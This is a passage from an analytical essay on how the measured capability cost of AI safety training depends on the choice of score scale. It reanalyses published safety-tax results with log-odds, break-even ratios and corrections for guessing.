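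The essay also points out that other curves can fit benchmark scores as well as the S-shaped one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and would give different intervals. It treats this as a relatively minor issue because index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain ranks. That correlation is reassuring for broad trends, but a capability loss is usually a small difference between two similar models, and the essay says the choice of curve can change such details. The more serious issue, according to the essay, is that the index assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores determine capability only up to an increasing transformation.

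The essay's discussion of games suggests that the dispute matters most for claims about capability in general. Chess ratings work well because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as winning. Similarly, a company that uses a model to solve a known kind of maths problem may care only about the share it solves, which points measure directly. For claims about general capability, logits are a defensible choice, but an analyst who uses them should also show the results on other scales.

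### How much distortion reverses the result

Economists have the same difficulty with surveys that ask people to rate their lives on a numbered scale. Bond and Lang showed in 2019 that some transformation can reverse virtually any finding from such data. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, ask how extreme the transformation has to be. They rescale the distances between neighbouring answers to add up to 1 and calculate:

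distortion = standard deviation of the distances / largest possible standard deviation

A value of 0 means the answers are evenly spaced, and 1 means that a single jump covers the whole scale. In the experiments, most people used survey scales almost evenly. The researchers then reproduced more than 28,000 estimates from 73 wellbeing papers. About 25% of the estimates could change sign under a plausible distortion, compared with about 60% if any increasing transformation was allowed.

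When the scale changed, the effects of unemployment and income on wellbeing mostly kept their signs, but the amount of income that offsets unemployment varied substantially. A claim that one safety method reduces capability four times as much as another is also about relative size, so it is similarly sensitive to the choice of scale.

Their distortion measure doesn't transfer neatly to benchmark scores, because the result depends on how the analyst divides the percentage scale into bands. A distortion of 0.011 makes the two losses in the opening example equal if the analyst uses 100 one-point bands, but the figure rises to 0.06 with ten ten-point bands. The analyst also can't use their limits on plausible distortion, because those limits come from how people answer surveys.

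For two drops on one benchmark, a *break-even ratio* is easier to interpret. It is the length of the longer drop divided by that of the shorter, after removing any part of the scale that both cover. In the opening example, it is 5/2 = 2.5, so the large model lost more if a point between 93% and 95% is worth over 2.5 times as much as a point between 55% and 60%. In log-odds it is worth 4.4 times as much, so the order of the two drops reverses.

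| Scale | Small model, 60% to 55% | Large model, 95% to 93% | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 5.0 | 2.0 | Small |
| Logarithm of the score | 0.087 | 0.021 | Small |
| Probit | 0.128 | 0.169 | Large |
| Log-odds | 0.205 | 0.358 | Large |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 0.118 | 0.336 | Large |

The logarithm of the score reflects the proportion of right answers lost, and the logarithm of the error rate reflects the proportional rise in wrong ones. These are the extremes among commonly used scales, so a ranking that holds on both will probably hold on the others.

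A practical check has four steps:

1. See whether one drop contains the other. If it does, their order holds on every scale.
2. If not, calculate the break-even ratio.
3. Recalculate both losses in points, log-odds and the two logarithms, with a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests.
4. Resample the items, as for a paired interval, and count how often the order reverses on each scale.

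Whether a break-even ratio is high enough depends on where the scores lie. Between 30% and 70%, the log-odds value of a percentage point varies by a factor of only 1.2, so a ratio of 1.5 is fairly safe, but between 50% and 95% it varies by a factor of more than five, and the same ratio offers little protection against a change of scale. The fourth step is needed because the scores at the ends of each interval are estimates, and a change in the result on one test item can decide whether the interval for one drop contains the interval for another.

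### Direct refusal and SafeChain

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, reported one of the largest differences in capability cost between two kinds of safety data. They trained reasoning models on 1,000 safety examples of one kind or the other. Examples in the DirectRefusal set contain a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, while those in the SafeChain set contain long reasoning. These are the results for s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model:

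| Benchmark | Baseline | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | DirectRefusal loss | SafeChain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 40.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% | 26.7 points, 1.47 logits | 10.0 points, 0.44 logits |
| GPQA | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% | 23.2 points, 0.95 logits | 7.1 points, 0.29 logits |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 48.8% | 87.4% | 42.8 points, 2.44 logits | 4.2 points, 0.45 logits |
| Average | 63.4% | 32.5% | 56.3% | 30.9 points, 1.62 logits | 7.1 points, 0.39 logits |

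The main ranking stays the same. Both methods start from the same baseline, and DirectRefusal ends lower on all three benchmarks, so its loss is larger on every increasing scale and with any positive weights on the benchmarks.

The size of the difference is less certain. On average, DirectRefusal lowers scores 4.4 times as much as SafeChain in points and 4.1 times as much in log-odds. That agreement is partly luck, because on MATH-500 the ratio is 10 in points, 5.4 in log-odds, 4.5 in the logarithm of the error rate and 13 in the logarithm of the score. SafeChain's largest loss is also on a different benchmark depending on the scale, AIME24 in points and MATH-500 in log-odds. However, the log-odds losses are nearly equal, and the ten points lost on AIME24 are just three problems.

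DirectRefusal also reduced harmful answers much more than SafeChain did, from 60.4% to 0.8%, compared with 30.8% after SafeChain. The ranking therefore does not show which method loses less capability at the same level of safety.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPQA with two more models, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B, which developers had trained from the same original model with different reasoning data. After training on DirectRefusal, the losses were:

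| Model | Change in GPQA score | Points lost | Logits lost | Logits lost, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% to 35.4% | 23.2 | 0.95 | 1.62 |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% to 40.4% | 15.2 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| LIMO32B | 49.5% to 34.8% | 14.6 | 0.60 | 1.17 |

s1.1-32B started above DeepSeek32B and ended below it, so it lost more on every scale. It only just fails the same test against LIMO32B, which ended one question lower. The break-even ratio is 18, so no reasonable scale would reverse that order.

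The order of DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B does depend on the scale. DeepSeek32B lost 30 questions and LIMO32B lost 29, and the break-even ratio is 1.09. Correcting for guessing on this four-option test reverses the order, because LIMO32B ended closer to chance. A one-question difference is also well within the noise, so the data don't support ranking either model above the other.

With SafeChain, LIMO32B answered 16 fewer questions correctly and s1.1-32B answered 14 fewer. LIMO32B's loss is also larger in log-odds, but its errors rose by 16% while those of s1.1-32B rose by 17%, so this order reverses too. LIMO32B's harmful answers also rose, from 29.5% to 30.5%. That rise may be noise, but there is no sign in these results that the lost capability came with any gain in safety.

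### When the benchmarks disagree

Papers that try to reduce the safety tax usually compare methods by their average score over several benchmarks. A method that scores higher on every benchmark keeps the higher average under any increasing transformation of each benchmark's scores and any positive weights. When each method scores higher on some benchmarks, some choice of scales reverses which one has the higher average.

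Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, have the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, with three sets of safety data and four benchmarks. In the table, a positive number means that the first option in the row kept more capability on average:

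| Comparison | Benchmarks won by the first option | Points | Log-odds | Logarithm of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal: rewritten or original | 4 of 4 | +30.2 | +1.49 | +0.95 |
| STAR-1: rewritten or original | 3 of 4 | +3.4 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Original data: R1-ACT or DirectRefusal | 2 of 4 | +2.5 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
| Rewritten data: STAR-1 or R1-ACT | 3 of 4 | +1.8 | −0.06 | −0.14 |

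Rewriting clearly helps with DirectRefusal. It also raises all four scores with R1-ACT, by 21.2 points on average, so both results hold on any scale. The average gain of 3.4 points with STAR-1 depends on the scale. Rewriting raises three scores but lowers MMLU-Pro from 11.0% to 7.6%, which is a small loss in points but almost a third of the score. MMLU-Pro also has 12,032 of the 14,049 questions, so pooling all the questions would turn the average gain into a loss of 2.2 points.

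There is good reason not to rely on MMLU-Pro here. Its questions have up to ten options, so random guessing would score about 10%, and a score of 7.6% suggests that many answers were missing or unreadable. Even the untrained s1.1 model scored only 28.7%, half the 57.4% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. Someone should find out why those answers failed before choosing a scale.

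Averaging percentage changes creates another problem. Sun, Zhang and colleagues summarise their mitigation method with an average gain over ten safety and capability benchmarks. Their method, OGPSA, removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with performance on a small sample of general data. The average gain is a mean of relative changes, so a benchmark with a low baseline can dominate it. These are their results for supervised safety training of Qwen2.5-7B, with two summaries recalculated in points:

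| Summary | Ordinary training | LoRA | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative change, all ten benchmarks | +33.9% | +36.4% | +39.1% |
| Average change in points, all ten benchmarks | +9.9 | +10.3 | +10.2 |
| Average change in points, six capability benchmarks | −3.3 | −4.5 | −1.2 |

LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, moves slightly ahead of OGPSA when the average gain is measured in percentage points instead of relative to the baseline. OGPSA's lead in relative terms depends heavily on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the baseline scored 3.3%, OGPSA 3.6% and LoRA 0.7%. That gap of about three points between OGPSA and LoRA adds 8.8 percentage points to OGPSA's lead in average relative gain, more than three times its overall lead of 2.6. Sun, Zhang and colleagues do warn that the average combines unlike benchmarks and that readers should check the separate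 scores.

Those scores support the main claim about capability. OGPSA beats ordinary training on all six capability benchmarks, so it loses less capability on any scale. It also beats LoRA on five of the six and trails by 0.06 points on the other. The average that mixes safety with capability is less robust to the choice of scale.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Pretraining* that adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data lowered its average score across seven benchmarks by two to four points. When they added this material throughout pretraining, scores on two benchmarks fell by 11 points each: ARC Easy, a science test, from 85% to 74%, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 66% to 55%. In log-odds, the ARC Easy loss is larger, at 0.69 against 0.46. But PIQA has only two options per question, so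 guessing alone would score about 50%. After correcting for guessing, the PIQA loss is larger, at 1.44 logits against 0.75. "Two to four points" describes the average fairly, but it doesn't show that the model's advantage over guessing on PIQA fell from 16 points to 5.

An increasing transformation of a single benchmark's scale cannot change whether a score rose or fell. In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) trained a model with separate rewards for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and its GSM8K accuracy rose by about four points over the starting model. They report comparable gains on two other reasoning tests. If those gains exceed the noise, the method did not reduce capability on these tests compared with the starting model, whatever the scale. A rival method trained for eight times as many steps scored within 0.15 points of QA-LIGN on GSM8K, a difference of about two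 problems, so noise makes their ranking uncertain.

### Do only smaller models pay?

Canale cites an early result in which training on human feedback hurt smaller models and helped larger ones. On any one benchmark, this result holds on every scale, because changing the scale doesn't turn a fall into a rise. The result is less secure for an average over several benchmarks, since a model can gain on some and lose on others, and the scale can determine whether the gains outweigh the losses.

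The weaker claim that larger models have a *smaller* tax is much harder to establish. If both models lose capability and the larger one scores higher both before and after training, neither model's drop spans the full range of the other's, so some scale will always reverse the result, as log-odds did in the opening example. The developer can still make the claim for a stated scale and give the break-even ratio. The only ranking of the two losses that could hold on every scale is that the larger model lost more, which is the case if it started ahead of the smaller one and ended behind it.
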